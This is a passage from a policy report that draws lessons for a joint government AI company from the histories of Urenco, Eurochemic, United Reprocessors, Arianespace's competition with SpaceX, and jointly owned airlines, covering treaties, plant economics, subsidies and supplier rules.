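| Cardiff, Article II | Guarantees Urenco and Areva a supply of centrifuges | None, so Britain could not use it to demand machines |

The panel may have concluded too quickly that the Treaty of Almelo is no obstacle to a British military plant. The panel does not discuss Article IV, under which a government may use information it has received under the treaty only for the joint collaboration, "except as may otherwise be agreed". Britain would arguably need its partners' agreement to use such information in a military plant.

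In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, Dutch foreign minister Berendsen (2026) wrote that when Urenco was founded, Britain reserved the right to use the company's technology for national defence, and that Urenco was therefore obliged to cooperate. The letter also described the British plan as a contribution to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. The panel could not tell whether anyone had written the reservation down at the time. If the partners did agree to it in 1970, it might be the kind of exception that Article IV allows.

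The partners could also stop the plan through their shares. The panel found that neither governmental committee has an explicit power to refuse centrifuges to a member. But Urenco and Orano each own half of ETC, so the Dutch, German or French side could instruct its representatives to vote against supplying them. Such a vote would formally be an internal company matter, and the public might never learn about it. The panel expects the partners to agree to the plan. France in particular has little reason to object, because its own plant with ETC centrifuges already provides low-enriched uranium for naval reactors.

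This undercuts the separation that the IAEA group admired. Urenco's most political decision in decades may depend on shareholder votes at a manufacturing company, and the committee that the governments created for political questions has no clear authority over it. The founders of an AI company should expect the same request from a member's armed forces, probably much earlier. They would do better to write down who may use the technology for defence, whether that use must take place outside the company, and whose consent it needs. A rule based on purpose alone will be hard to check, because the same uranium can fuel a submarine or a bomb, and AI models are no easier to confine to one use.

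Germany had made no public statement on the British request when the panel wrote. The panel noted that the government was under less pressure to comment because the German shares were in private hands. Buying those shares would make it harder for the government to stay silent. According to *Die Welt*, the utilities want to sell partly because Urenco is becoming more involved in military work. Mona Neubaur, the minister responsible for nuclear oversight in the state where the Gronau plant stands, told Wyputta (2026), in *Atomare Rüstung*, that the reported purchase stunned her. She objected to the government spending so much while supporting the company's turn from energy towards military use.

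## Securing the members' custom: why Eurochemic closed

Unlike Urenco's governments, Eurochemic's members were free to compete with their joint company. Eurochemic built a working plant but shut it after about eight years of operation, although the members' power stations were producing more spent fuel than the plant could treat.

### Eight years of operation

Eurochemic's founding Convention dates from December 1957 and took effect in July 1959. According to *Eurochemic*, a brochure by Belgoprocess, the Belgian company that later took over the site, the plant's first stone was laid on 7 July 1960 and the plant opened on 7 July 1966. It then had 378 employees of 13 nationalities, who spent much of the next two years on training and finishing work. Full operation began in 1968.

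The members first provided $21.4 million and later raised this to $35.75 million. The first figure exceeds the $20 million in the founding texts, probably because Spain bought shares when it joined in 1959.

Belgoprocess gives these totals for 1966 to 1974:

| Material | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Natural and low-enriched uranium treated | 181.5 tonnes, including 95.5 from commercial reactors |
| Highly enriched fuel treated, from test reactors | 30.6 tonnes |
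| Plutonium separated | 677 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium recovered | 1,363 kg |

The two kinds of fuel add up to 212 tonnes, close to the 220 tonnes that Eurochemic reported. The plant could treat at most 60 tonnes of uranium a year, or 510 tonnes between July 1966 and the end of 1974. The 181.5 tonnes of natural and low-enriched uranium used 36 per cent of that capacity, or 43 per cent if capacity is counted only from 1968. These percentages somewhat understate how busy the plant was, because it also spent time treating highly enriched fuel.

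Accounts of the closing date differ. The board decided to shut the plant at the end of June 1974, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 December 1975* (1976), a competition ruling on a rival venture. Eurochemic dates the shutdown to the end of 1974, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency dates the end of operations to 1975. These dates may mark successive steps in the same closure. The June date was just before the end of the company's first 15 years. The company continued after that, mainly to deal with its waste.

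### A small plant with varied work

Eurochemic took fuel from many different reactors, and the fuel elements varied in length and alloy, which complicated the work. The staff waited until they had collected enough fuel before starting the plant. Laboratories on the site were testing new processes at the same time. All this made the plant useful for research, but it allowed few of the long, uniform runs that would have kept costs down.

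The plant's size was a bigger problem. The European Commission estimated that a kilogram of fuel cost less than half as much to reprocess in a plant for 1,500 tonnes a year as in one for 300 tonnes, if both ran at full capacity. The larger plant needed less than twice the capital. About 80 per cent of a plant's costs at full capacity were fixed, so running below capacity saved little.

These estimates give a rough idea of Eurochemic's position. A plant for 60 tonnes is five times smaller again than one for 300, and the table assumes that the cost per kilogram doubles at each step:

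| Yearly capacity | Share of capacity in use | Cost per kilogram (full 1,500-tonne plant = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 tonnes | 100% | 1 |
| 300 tonnes | 100% | 2 |
| 60 tonnes | 100% | 4 |
| 60 tonnes | 40% | 8.8 |

If customers had paid only what a 1,500-tonne plant running at full capacity needed to break even, Eurochemic's income would have covered about 11 per cent of its costs. If Eurochemic's own plant had also been full, its income would have covered about 25 per cent. More fuel would have helped a great deal, but it could not have made so small a plant competitive with a large one.

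This is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the company's accounts. No 1,500-tonne plant for this type of fuel existed in Europe while Eurochemic was running. Its early competitors were the British at Windscale and the French at Marcoule, who were already reprocessing in the late 1950s. Military programmes then shrank and left the industry with spare capacity, as Allday explained in *International Co-operation in the Supply of Nuclear Fuel Cycle Services* (1977), a paper from British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL). An operator with spare capacity gains from any contract that pays more than the extra cost of doing the work. Eurochemic could hardly have charged enough to cover its full costs against such competitors.

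The members' capital of $35.75 million comes to about $170 per kilogram for the 212 tonnes of fuel treated, not counting what customers paid or what the members added later. The Commission expected a plant treating 1,500 tonnes a year to cost 400 million units of account, or about 18 units per kilogram before interest if it ran at full output for 15 years. The comparison is a little unfair to Eurochemic, because its capital also paid for research and training.

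### Asking thirteen countries for more money

Because the original budget ran only to 1964 and the plant opened in 1966, Eurochemic needed more money before it had treated any fuel.

Eurochemic's members raised its capital by two-thirds and later paid in more to prevent bankruptcy, so the voting rules for capital increases did not cut off its funding entirely. But the members were paying to keep a small plant open, when the company needed a much larger one.

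Governments were also losing interest in joint nuclear projects. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2023) writes that its early phase of joint research and development, which included Eurochemic, "came to a natural end during the late 1960s". Eurochemic had only just reached full operation by then.

A larger plant was still under discussion after the shutdown, but the company never built it. The European Commission mentions a plan to replace the old plant with one that could handle 300 tonnes a year, with the first half opening in 1981. Under the Convention, every member government would have had to approve it, including those of France and West Germany, where national plants were already running or planned. Even at full capacity, it would have cost more than twice as much per kilogram as the 1,500-tonne plant that German firms wanted to build.

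### Enough fuel, but no duty to send it

Neither the Convention nor the Statutes obliged the members to send their spent fuel to Eurochemic or stopped them from building their own plants. The company, however, needed every government's consent to accept outside fuel, so it could not easily replace a member that sent its fuel elsewhere.

The European Commission's forecasts show how much business the members could have offered. They cover oxide fuel, the type that most new power reactors used:

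| Member country | Fuel due for reprocessing in 1975 (tonnes) | In 1980 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 55 | 230 |
| Switzerland | 28 | 52 |
| Spain | 19 | 93 |
| Sweden | 12 | 140 |
| Italy | 10 | 30 |
| Belgium | 5 | 30 |
| France | 5 | 100 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 134 | 685 |

In the first year after the shutdown, these eight countries alone expected to have more than twice as much fuel as the old plant could treat. The only plant in Europe then available for oxide fuel was a German pilot plant at Karlsruhe, with a capacity of 40 tonnes a year.

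The members could probably have supported a large joint plant as well. The Commission thought that operators would build a 1,500-tonne plant only if they could count on at least half that amount from the start. The eight countries' demand in 1980, 685 tonnes, fell just short, but the Commission expected it to grow quickly afterwards. A joint plant opening in 1981 or 1982 could have been viable, but only if nearly all the members had used it and the forecasts had been right.

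The members had little financial reason to rely on a joint plant. Reprocessing made up no more than 7 per cent of the cost of the nuclear fuel cycle and less than 3 per cent of the price of electricity, so a government that wanted its own industry could pay for an inefficient plant without noticeably raising the price of power. Scheinman (2004; first published 1981), in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, adds that countries planning breeder reactors, which need reprocessed plutonium, expected their national plants to be about as large as a joint one. They could have economies of scale without the trouble of managing a plant with foreign partners.

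Smaller countries had more to gain from sharing, but they could not make up for the loss of West Germany, which had by far the most fuel in both years.

### United Reprocessors, a cartel with a guaranteed workload

On 12 October 1971, BNFL, the French atomic energy commission and the German firm KEWA agreed to set up United Reprocessors, a joint company with equal shares. The French commission was also one of Eurochemic's two largest shareholders. A companion ruling with the same title, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 December 1975* (1976), lists KEWA's owners as Bayer, Hoechst, Gelsenberg and Nukem, which also owned the Karlsruhe pilot plant.

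According to Allday, the partners feared that Europe would build too many plants. United Reprocessors was therefore mainly a way to sell their services jointly and coordinate their investments. Each partner kept its own plants, and the agreement divided up the market for oxide fuel:

- The partners would reprocess oxide fuel only through United Reprocessors, whose board set the marketing policy and allocated the work.
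- BNFL and the French commission would each limit their capacity to 800 tonnes a year unless the other partners agreed to more.
- KEWA would not open a large plant until the British and French plants were full, which the partners expected in 1981 or 1982. It could then open one for about 1,500 tonnes.
- The British and French plants would share the work equally at first, apart from fuel from certain power stations that went to the French plant at La Hague.
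- Once the German plant opened, the other two were guaranteed enough work to fill 80 per cent of their capacity in its first year and 90 per cent after that.

The European Commission found that the agreement restricted competition by fixing prices, sharing out work and limiting investment. It allowed the agreement anyway, because it feared that governments would otherwise pay for plants that were too small or opened too early. The exemption was to end once the three plants had averaged 75 per cent of capacity for two years in a row, or at the end of 1986 at the latest. Until then, the partners had to report their prices and contracts to the Commission. The Commission did not expect much competition from Eurochemic, even if the new plant at Mol went ahead.

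| | Eurochemic | United Reprocessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who owned the plants | The joint company | Each partner separately |
| Could members compete with it? | Yes | Not in oxide fuel |
| Limits on members' own capacity | None | 800 tonnes each for Britain and France, a later start for Germany |
| Guaranteed workload | None | 80 to 90 per cent for the British and French plants once the German one opened |
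| Technical knowledge | Members could use the company's results | Partners exchanged their own |

The French commission thus secured a minimum workload for its own plant at La Hague, something Eurochemic never had. A partner in United Reprocessors also had little freedom to offer Eurochemic a larger role in oxide fuel. The agreement came almost three years before the board's closing date. It made a recovery much less likely, though it did not cause Eurochemic's high costs.

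United Reprocessors' plans soon went wrong too. The Commission's high forecast for 1985 had included 800 tonnes of capacity in Britain and 1,000 tonnes in West Germany, but by 1977 Allday expected 100 tonnes in Britain and none in West Germany. According to Scheinman, the venture had persuaded the Germans to postpone their commercial plant. When they returned to the project at Gorleben, they faced strong domestic opposition to nuclear power and American pressure for further delay. West Germany never completed a commercial reprocessing plant, which suggests that a member that agrees to postpone its own project may lose the chance to build it.

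By 1977 the industry expected a shortage of reprocessing capacity in the 1980s. Even so, Allday wrote, United Reprocessors' shareholders would not build plants for outside customers without long-term commitments and large advance payments. Investors had to decide on a plant five to ten years before it opened and then needed about ten years of steady use. Eurochemic's members had shared the cost of building a plant without committing to use it.

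An AI company would need similar commitments, because it has to buy chips and train a model before it can sell access. Its founding governments could promise only part of the market. Reprocessing plants sold only to electricity companies, most of them under some form of public control, but most users of AI are private firms and individuals, who can choose any model. The governments could still commit their own departments to a minimum amount of use for several years and pay for some of it in advance, which would also help the company borrow.

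A promise to buy a minimum amount from the joint company should have conditions. Italy had to pay for Eurodif uranium that it could not use, and a ministry tied to an outdated AI model would have a similar complaint. The minimum purchase could lapse if the company's models fell clearly behind competitors on agreed tests. A ban on competing would be harder to negotiate, since no government is likely to close down a successful national AI firm for the sake of a joint one. A limit on public subsidies to competitors is more realistic.

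### Did France and Germany leave?

Eurochemic's report for 1981 lists France and Germany among the eleven countries that still had shareholders at the end of that year. Belgoprocess's brochure says instead that the two countries left the partnership soon after the plant opened, and its 2008 press kit says the plant shut down after they had abandoned the project. But the Convention did not allow either government to leave in its first 15 years.

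Only two governments left, the Netherlands in 1975 and Turkey a few years later. The 1981 report dates Turkey's departure to 1980, but the previous year's report, held in the Laka Foundation's library, gives 1978.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's notice of historian Jean-Marc Wolff's 1996 company history attributes the closure to the plant's small size and competition from national reprocessing projects. It does not mention a French or German departure either. Belgoprocess is probably describing the same events loosely. France and West Germany put their industrial effort into their own plants but kept their shares in Eurochemic.

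This may have been worse for the company than an open departure, because the two governments kept their votes in the Special Group, where either could block a new plant. Rules on withdrawal would not have applied, since neither had withdrawn. An AI treaty could remove a member's vote on expansion if the member stops using the company's services or starts funding a competitor.

### Eurochemic as a training centre

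Scheinman argues that Eurochemic did what governments founded it to do, which was to train specialists, try out different fuels and techniques, and gain industrial experience. On this account, they did not mean it to replace national plants, although some of the smaller members may have hoped that it would grow into a single European business. Scheinman therefore rejects the view that its closure proves multinational ventures unworkable.

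Eurochemic's role in training is well documented. About a hundred young specialists from the member countries worked on the project in its early years, and Belgoprocess reports that early employees later held important posts in international nuclear organizations and companies. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Eurochemic 1956-90*, a summary of the company's history, praises its "outstanding contribution" to nuclear chemistry in Europe, especially as a training ground.

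Scheinman's account of the founders' aims is incomplete, however, because they wanted Eurochemic to succeed as a business as well as train specialists. Its stated purpose, according to the Historical Archives of the European Union's *European Company for the Chemical Processing of Irradiated Fuels*, combined research and industrial activity with training. The same entry describes the original objective as forming "the nucleus of a European reprocessing industry". The founders had also divided the shares partly with a commercial plant in mind. Eurochemic trained specialists successfully, but it failed as a business and did not form that nucleus.

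The common explanation that members learned reprocessing at Mol and then used that knowledge to compete probably accounts for less of Eurochemic's failure than it seems to. France was already reprocessing at Marcoule before Eurochemic existed, and Britain, which built the other large plant, was never a member. The explanation fits West Germany and Italy better, since both built their own pilot plants. But the European Commission attributed the German firms' experience to Karlsruhe, and KEWA was counting on United Reprocessors for the technology for its large plant.

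The plant's size seems to have contributed most to Eurochemic's closure, followed by the members' freedom to take their fuel elsewhere. Slow funding made both problems harder to solve. The spread of know-how seems to have mattered least, though it might matter more for an AI company. A new reprocessing plant took years to build even with trained staff, whereas an engineer returning from a joint AI laboratory could apply a new training method at a national one within weeks, if the national laboratory had enough chips.

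### The costs after closure

Eurochemic stopped earning money from reprocessing in 1974 but still had radioactive waste and a contaminated building to look after. By the end of 1981 its staff had mixed 1,414 cubic metres of medium-level waste into bitumen, a tar-like material, and had 7,908 drums in storage. That December, a chemical reaction set fire to the contents of four drums while workers were filling them. The company reported that the consequences were limited.

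Meanwhile, Belgium considered reopening the plant. A 1978 agreement with Eurochemic provided for a Belgian takeover, and in 1984 the government founded Belgoprocess to take over the site and possibly resume reprocessing. More than 190 employees, some of whom may also have been handling waste, kept the installations in working order for about ten years while they waited for a decision.

By 1986 the government had given up the idea of reopening the plant, and it ordered its radioactive waste agency, NIRAS, to buy all the shares in Belgoprocess. Belgoprocess dismantled two small buildings as a trial and started on the main plant in 1990. It had to clear 106 concrete cells containing about 1,500 tonnes of metal equipment. The estimate of the work required rose from 403 person-years to 600, partly because the first inventory had been wrong and partly because Belgoprocess decided to clean far more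 material for reuse.

The total cost of removing the plant stayed close to the planned €175 million. Dismantling cost almost twice as much as expected, but the extra cleaning left much less waste to process and store. The members had invested $35.75 million in the company, or roughly €160 million in 2008 money, so removing the plant cost about as much as they had put in.

According to Belgoprocess, the 13 countries put together a budget that let the Belgian government pay for the decommissioning. Belgian households and firms also help pay for such work through an electricity charge, which goes into a NIRAS fund for old waste and disused nuclear plants. Demolition of the main building began in June 2008, more than 33 years after reprocessing ended, and Belgoprocess expected to clear the site by 2013.

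## Placing contracts and meeting private competition: Arianespace and SpaceX

Arianespace, the French company that sells launches on Europe's Ariane rockets, had two advantages over Eurochemic. European governments paid to develop the rockets, and they promised to prefer them for launching their own satellites. In return, Arianespace had to keep buying parts from firms in the countries that had paid. It led the commercial launch market for most of three decades on these terms, then lost the lead to SpaceX, an American company Elon Musk founded in 2002.

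### From a government's budget to a launch contract

In the 1970s NASA would launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, only if its owners did not use it commercially. This made France and several partners more determined to build their own rocket, according to Villafranca Izquierdo (2026), in *À quoi tient la pérennité du programme de fusées Ariane ?*

The European Space Agency (ESA), an intergovernmental organization, develops the Ariane rockets. Each member state decides whether to join a launcher programme and how much to pay. A rule called geographic return then gives that state's industry a matching share of the work, as the Cour des comptes, the French state auditor, explains in its *Rapport public annuel 2019* (2019).

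Once a rocket is ready, Arianespace takes over. In a Declaration opened for signature on 14 January 1980, the governments entrusted it with making, selling and launching Ariane. The Declaration took effect three months later, and the governments have renewed or replaced it several times. The French government told the Assemblée nationale that a later version, though called a declaration, was a true intergovernmental agreement and binding on its parties.

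Suppose a government pays €100 million towards a rocket that costs €4 billion to develop, or 2.5 per cent of the total:

1. ESA places roughly €100 million of development contracts with that country's firms, minus its own running costs. One of them equips a workshop to make fuel tanks.
2. ESA lends Arianespace the publicly funded tools, designs and patents free of charge, and the workshop can go on using them.
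3. Arianespace orders rockets and has to keep the division of work from the development phase. The country's firms therefore get about 2.5 per cent of the production work.
4. A satellite operator buys a launch, and part of its payment goes to the workshop for the next tank.

The launch price has to cover production and operations, but not the original €4 billion in development money, which nobody repays. In return, the government gets industrial work and a European rocket.

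The Tractatenblad's *Verklaring van bepaalde Europese Regeringen inzake de produktiefase van de Ariane-draagraket* (2001), the Dutch treaty series, prints the 2001 version of the Declaration in English. Together with the original text, which the Japanese space agency JAXA reproduces, it shows how much the company's managers could decide:

| Decision | Arianespace's freedom |
|---|---|
| Suppliers | Existing firms, unless their offers were unreasonable |
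| Changes to the design | Needed the agreement of CNES, the French space agency |
| Prices for outside customers | Free under the original text, but Arianespace bore any loss |
| Sales outside the member states | Free, unless the governments vetoed a use as not peaceful |
| Launch dates | ESA and member governments had priority |
| Other business | Only in support of Ariane, and not in competition with it |

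If a supplier asked an unreasonable price or offered poor quality or late delivery, Arianespace could put the work out to tender. It first had to give its reasons to the supplier's government and the head of ESA, and look for a solution with them. The government could take its objection to a board of the participating states, which made a recommendation by simple majority. Even after a tender, the existing supplier could match the best price and had priority over equivalent offers. An outside firm had little reason to prepare a serious bid, because it would win only if the existing supplier did not match it. Intelsat, by contrast, considered nationality only when bids were comparable.

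The veto on sales was much less of a burden. A third of the governments could call a meeting within four weeks of hearing about a proposed contract. The committee then had to meet within two weeks and decide within another four, and only a two-thirds majority could block the sale. Arianespace had an answer within ten weeks, and could go ahead if the governments did nothing. An AI company could use a similar procedure for sensitive customers, with shorter deadlines. The supplier rule would suit an AI company badly, because the best chips and data-centre equipment change every year or two.

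### Why Arianespace did well at first

Arianespace carried out its first launch in 1984, and by the late 1980s it had about half of the commercial launch market. Its most successful rocket, Ariane 4, flew 116 times between 1988 and 2003 and failed only three times. Launching two satellites together split the cost of a launch between customers, and the spaceport in French Guiana is close to the equator, where the Earth's rotation helps rockets more in reaching geostationary orbit.

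Public money helped Arianespace a great deal. Besides the free tools and designs, governments helped to fund the spaceport. France also agreed to pay victims of a launch accident, and under the 2001 terms could recover no more than 400 million francs per launch from Arianespace. A private competitor would have had to insure itself or find a similar guarantee.

American policy also helped Arianespace. NASA had planned to launch nearly everything on the Space Shuttle, so American manufacturers were winding down production of other rockets. The *Challenger* accident in January 1986 grounded the Shuttle, and in August President Ronald Reagan took it out of the commercial launch business. American companies did not start commercial launches on their own rockets until 1989. Ariane was also grounded for over a year after a failure in May 1986, but Arianespace still had a production line and a commercial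 sales team when flights resumed.

The United States also subsidized launches, so subsidies alone don't explain Arianespace's success. In 1984 an American firm, Transpace Carriers, complained to the US trade authorities that Arianespace, with support from European governments, undercharged foreign customers. Reagan rejected the complaint the following year because the American government's practices were not very different.

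Geographic return applied throughout these years, yet Arianespace led the market while its competitors also depended on governments and discarded a rocket after every flight.

### How SpaceX pulled ahead

In 2014, when European governments decided to build Ariane 6, Ariane 5 and SpaceX's Falcon 9 each flew six times.

| Year | Ariane 5 and 6 launches | Falcon 9 launches |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 6 | 6 |
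| 2018 | 6 | 20 |
| 2022 | 3 | 60 |
| 2024 | 1 | 132 |
| 2025 | 4 | 165 |

SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster, the large lower part of the rocket, in December 2015. In March 2017 it reused one to launch a satellite for SES, a Luxembourg company that had long been an Arianespace customer. SpaceX still builds a new upper stage for every flight. More than two-thirds of its launches in 2025 carried satellites for Starlink, its own internet network, so its lead in sales to outside customers is smaller than the table suggests.

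Arianespace and SpaceX differ less in price than in number of launches. An Ariane 5 launch cost very roughly €150 million to €180 million, usually split between two satellites. SpaceX advertised a Falcon 9 for about $62 million in the late 2010s. Ariane 6's developers aimed for about €75 million for the version with two boosters and €115 million for the version with four. At those prices, the larger Ariane 6 would cost about €10 million per tonne carried towards geostationary orbit, and a Falcon 9 with a reusable booster about $11 million.

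But SpaceX's costs were probably much lower than its prices. In 2020 Musk estimated that each additional flight with a used booster cost about $15 million. If that was roughly right, SpaceX could undercut a competitor whenever it needed to and spend its margin on new rockets. Ariane 6 could not meet its own targets without more public money.

### Ariane 6: ten years and a new subsidy

In 2012 France wanted a new rocket while Germany preferred to upgrade Ariane 5, and ministers paid for work on both. They settled on Ariane 6 on 2 December 2014. The new rocket was meant to cut launch costs by 40 per cent and fly up to 12 times a year, according to IEDOM, the French central bank's agency for overseas territories.

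ArianeGroup's *Lancement de la production des 14 premières Ariane 6 de série* (2019) still gave dates of 2020 for the first flight and 2021 to 2023 for the next 14. The rocket first flew on 9 July 2024, four years late by the French Sénat's count. Ariane 5 had retired a year earlier, and Russia had withdrawn its Soyuz rockets from French Guiana in 2022. Europe therefore had no heavy rocket of its own until Ariane 6 flew, and ESA had to buy Falcon 9 launches for its Euclid telescope and for European navigation satellites.

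Villafranca Izquierdo puts the development cost of Ariane 6 at about €4 billion, compared with €7 billion for Ariane 5, but warns that total costs are hard to establish. France supplied 55.6 per cent of the development money (about €2.2 billion) and Germany 20.8 per cent (about €0.8 billion).

Ariane 6 flew four times in 2025. The version with four boosters first flew in February 2026, according to ESA's *Liftoff as Ariane 6 takes flight for the first time* (2026). SatNews' *Ariane 6 Turbopump Anomaly Delays Launch Cadence* (2026) reported that a turbopump fault then limited the rocket to six flights that year. The tenth flight overall, on 24 November, carried 36 satellites for Amazon's internet network, and the next is due on 17 December, according to Parsonson's *Arianespace Completes 10th Ariane 6 Flight With Next Expected on 17 December* (2026). Amazon is Ariane 6's largest commercial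 customer, and it is building the network to compete with Starlink.

At a summit in Seville in November 2023, before Ariane 6 had flown, the governments promised further support of up to €340 million a year for flights 16 to 42. In return, industry promised to cut its costs by an average of 11 per cent, according to Space Intel Report's *When ESA saw the Ariane 6 business plan in 2023*. CNES's *Space Summit* places these 27 flights between 2026 and 2030, but if the December launch goes ahead, flight 16 will be the fifth of 2027.

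If the governments pay the full amount, this support comes to €68 million a launch at five launches a year, nearly as much as the original target price of the rocket's smaller version, and €34 million a launch at ten. Villafranca Izquierdo reports a target of nine to ten flights in 2027, and Aviation Week's *ESA Sees 12 Ariane 6 Launches Doable In ’29* (2026) reports that 12 would be possible in 2029 with a manageable investment.

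### Geographic return or a small market?

Many critics blame geographic return and the need for agreement among governments. ArianeGroup, which makes the Ariane rockets, coordinates more than 600 companies in 13 countries (ArianeGroup 2024), whereas SpaceX makes most of the main parts of Falcon 9 itself. At hearings in 2012, CNES, Arianespace and the manufacturer Astrium all told the Cour des comptes that working through ESA was expensive, but each might have gained influence or money if ESA had played a smaller role. None of this evidence isolates the cost of geographic return.

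The other explanation is that Europe launched too few satellites to make reuse worthwhile. Suppose developing a reusable booster costs an extra €1 billion and saves €20 million per flight. Recovering the investment would then take 50 flights, or ten years at five flights a year and one year at fifty. A private firm with Arianespace's order book might therefore have rejected reuse too.

United Launch Alliance, an American company owned by Boeing and Lockheed Martin, announced its Vulcan rocket in 2015. It had no partner governments to satisfy, no geographic return requirement, and a strong position in American military launches. Yet Vulcan, like Ariane 6, was designed to be thrown away after each flight, and it first flew in January 2024, more than four years behind its original schedule. The delay to Ariane 6 and the decision against reuse are therefore poor evidence against joint projects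 in particular.

Geographic return may still have made reuse less attractive. In 2018 Alain Charmeau, then head of ArianeGroup, told *Der Spiegel* that if Europe guaranteed ten launches a year and each rocket could fly ten times, the company would build only one rocket a year and could not send its teams home until the next one. He overstated the problem, because a Falcon-style rocket still needs a new upper stage for each flight. But governments that had paid for work at particular factories had good reason to share his worry. Villafranca Izquierdo adds that France valued Ariane partly because it sustained the industry behind its submarine-launched nuclear missiles, an aim that a commercial launch company would not normally have.

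In 2019, the French state auditor criticized the technical choice as "cautious" and warned that Ariane 6 might not stay competitive, according to BloombergQuint's *Europe's Ariane 6 Rocket Is Doomed Even Before First Flight, Auditor Finds*. The French Defence Ministry thought the auditors overrated how well SpaceX's business model would work in Europe, according to de Selding's *French Defense Ministry*. But it agreed that Europe's launch industry could not survive without much more government support.

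Arianespace's guaranteed market was also less secure than it looked. Governments had promised to prefer Ariane only if it was not unreasonably worse on cost, reliability or suitability. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration by certain European governments on the Ariane launcher production phase* records Britain's understanding that buying services from a private operator did not count as a national programme, which would leave such purchases outside the promise. The database also records Norway's objection to having to prefer Ariane for every launch. In June 2024, days before Ariane 6 first flew, the European weather-satellite organization EUMETSAT moved a satellite from Ariane 6 to a Falcon 9. De Selding's *ESA governments OK $365m/year in Ariane 6 rocket support* reports that the Seville agreement guaranteed at least four government missions a year on average. American law generally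 reserves the US government's satellites for American rockets.

SpaceX relied on governments too. In 2006 NASA awarded it $278 million to develop a cargo service to the International Space Station. In December 2008, when SpaceX was close to bankruptcy and Falcon 9 had not yet flown, NASA awarded it a further $1.6 billion for 12 cargo flights. SatNews also lists a $2.29 billion award to SpaceX from the US Space Force for a military data network.

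The terms of those early contracts mattered as much as the money. NASA paid fixed amounts when SpaceX reached agreed milestones, and left the company to design the rocket and choose its suppliers. NASA later verified that SpaceX had spent about $300 million developing the first Falcon 9. Using its own cost model, NASA estimated that the same rocket would have cost it $1.7 billion to $4 billion, depending on how it managed the contract. The first Falcon 9 was smaller than Ariane 6, so their budgets are not directly comparable. But NASA's estimates were far above SpaceX's spending even though NASA is a national agency without geographic return, which suggests that traditional public contracting accounts for a good part of the gap that people blame on European cooperation.

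The small market and the choice of technology probably explain most of Ariane 6's original disadvantage. Geographic return better explains why Arianespace struggled to respond once Falcon 9 became cheaper, since its managers could not rebuild the supply chain around the lowest-cost firms. Arianespace had about thirty years to establish itself before SpaceX became a serious competitor, whereas a joint AI company would face strong private competitors from the start, most of them free to change suppliers.

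### New owners and a different way to place contracts

The governments first tried to solve the problem by giving the manufacturer more control. Airbus and Safran combined their rocket businesses in ArianeGroup, and on 31 December 2016 CNES transferred its shares in Arianespace to the new group. Arianespace became the sales arm of the company that built its rockets. In theory, ArianeGroup would cut costs because it would bear the losses if Ariane 6 did not sell.

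The governments accepted this in a new Declaration, which appears in French in the Assemblée nationale's *Déclaration relative à la phase d'exploitation des lanceurs Ariane, Vega et Soyouz* (2017). But they kept the old supplier rule almost unchanged, including the existing supplier's right to match a competing offer. Every party had to consent to any amendment of the Declaration. ArianeGroup therefore took on more of the commercial risk without full control over its costs.

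The 2017 text also did not require ESA to fund continuing losses, or the companies to carry on a loss-making activity. Six years later, Europe had no other heavy rocket, so ArianeGroup was in a strong position when it asked for help. At Seville, the governments took back part of the commercial risk. Founders of an AI company would do better to set a limit on such support before they depend on the company.

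The subsidy was part of a wider bargain between France, Germany and Italy, which had disagreed for nearly half a year, according to Atalayar's *Germany's industry gets in return commitment to compete with France's*. France got support for Ariane, and Germany got a promise of open competition for future rockets. Italy's Avio, which makes the smaller Vega rocket, gained the right to sell its own launches instead of going through Arianespace. ESA signed separate operating agreements with the two sides on 14 November 2025, according to its *Two arrangements mark a new step for Ariane 6 and Vega-C exploitation* (2025).

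The promised competition became the European Launcher Challenge. ESA states what it needs to launch but no longer specifies the rocket's design, according to *European Launcher Challenge* by DLR, the German space agency. ESA's *European Launcher Challenge* (2026) requires companies to reach orbit by the end of 2027, after which ESA contributes to their operational flights until 2030 at the latest. Companies must also demonstrate a more capable service by 2028, with private money covering at least 40 per cent of its cost.

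ESA also introduced a principle called "fair contribution", under which it chooses the best proposals and governments fund them afterwards, as Payload's *ESA Launches Its Launcher Challenge* explains. Under ordinary geographic return, governments commit money first and ESA then finds work for their industries. De Selding's *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* reports that some industry officials doubted governments would accept fair contribution, because it could mean subsidizing other countries' firms.

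The first three contracts, from August 2026, suggest that the doubters were largely right. The figures come from ESA's *First contracts kick off European Launcher Challenge* (2026):

| Company | Home country | Contract | Main funder | Other funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isar Aerospace | Germany | €197.8 million | Germany | Austria, Norway |
| Rocket Factory Augsburg | Germany | €186.9 million | Germany | Britain |
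| PLD Space | Spain | €158.9 million | Spain | Germany |

Each winner of the European Launcher Challenge still gets most of its money from its own government. However, European Spaceflight's *Discussions Underway to Relax Geo-Return for European Launcher Challenge* describes a policy that lets the winners decide how best to use their funds, which Arianespace could never do.

A fourth company, ArianeGroup's subsidiary MaiaSpace, was still negotiating in autumn 2026. It was the only company to ask for launch contracts instead of development money, and ESA said this had complicated the talks, according to Parsonson's *ESA Explains Delay in Signing MaiaSpace Launcher Challenge Contract* (2026). That is awkward for ESA, which presents the programme as a move from designing rockets to buying launches. A fifth company, Britain's Orbital Express Launch, withdrew after announcing in February that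 it was going into administration.

None of the three companies with contracts had reached orbit when they signed. Isar had come closest, with a 30-second flight in 2025. The three companies' first rockets will carry between 500 kilograms and a tonne, far too little for Ariane 6's main customers. For heavy satellites, Europe therefore still depends on one manufacturer and the old supplier rule.

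## Dividing the assets when members part: jointly owned airlines

Founders of a joint company usually give more thought to starting it than to ending it. Joint airlines are useful for studying how such companies end, because several groups of governments have founded one and later divided it. Most of these airlines date from colonial rule or the years just after it, when few of the members had enough passengers, money or trained pilots for their own airline.

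| Airline | Owners | Main disagreement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Airways, 1946–67 | Southern Rhodesia 50%, Northern Rhodesia 35%, Nyasaland 15% at the founding | Rhodesia's breakaway from Britain | Three national airlines replaced it |
| East African Airways, 1946–77 | Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania, a third each from 1970 | Choice of routes, unpaid money | Collapse, with a settlement seven years later |
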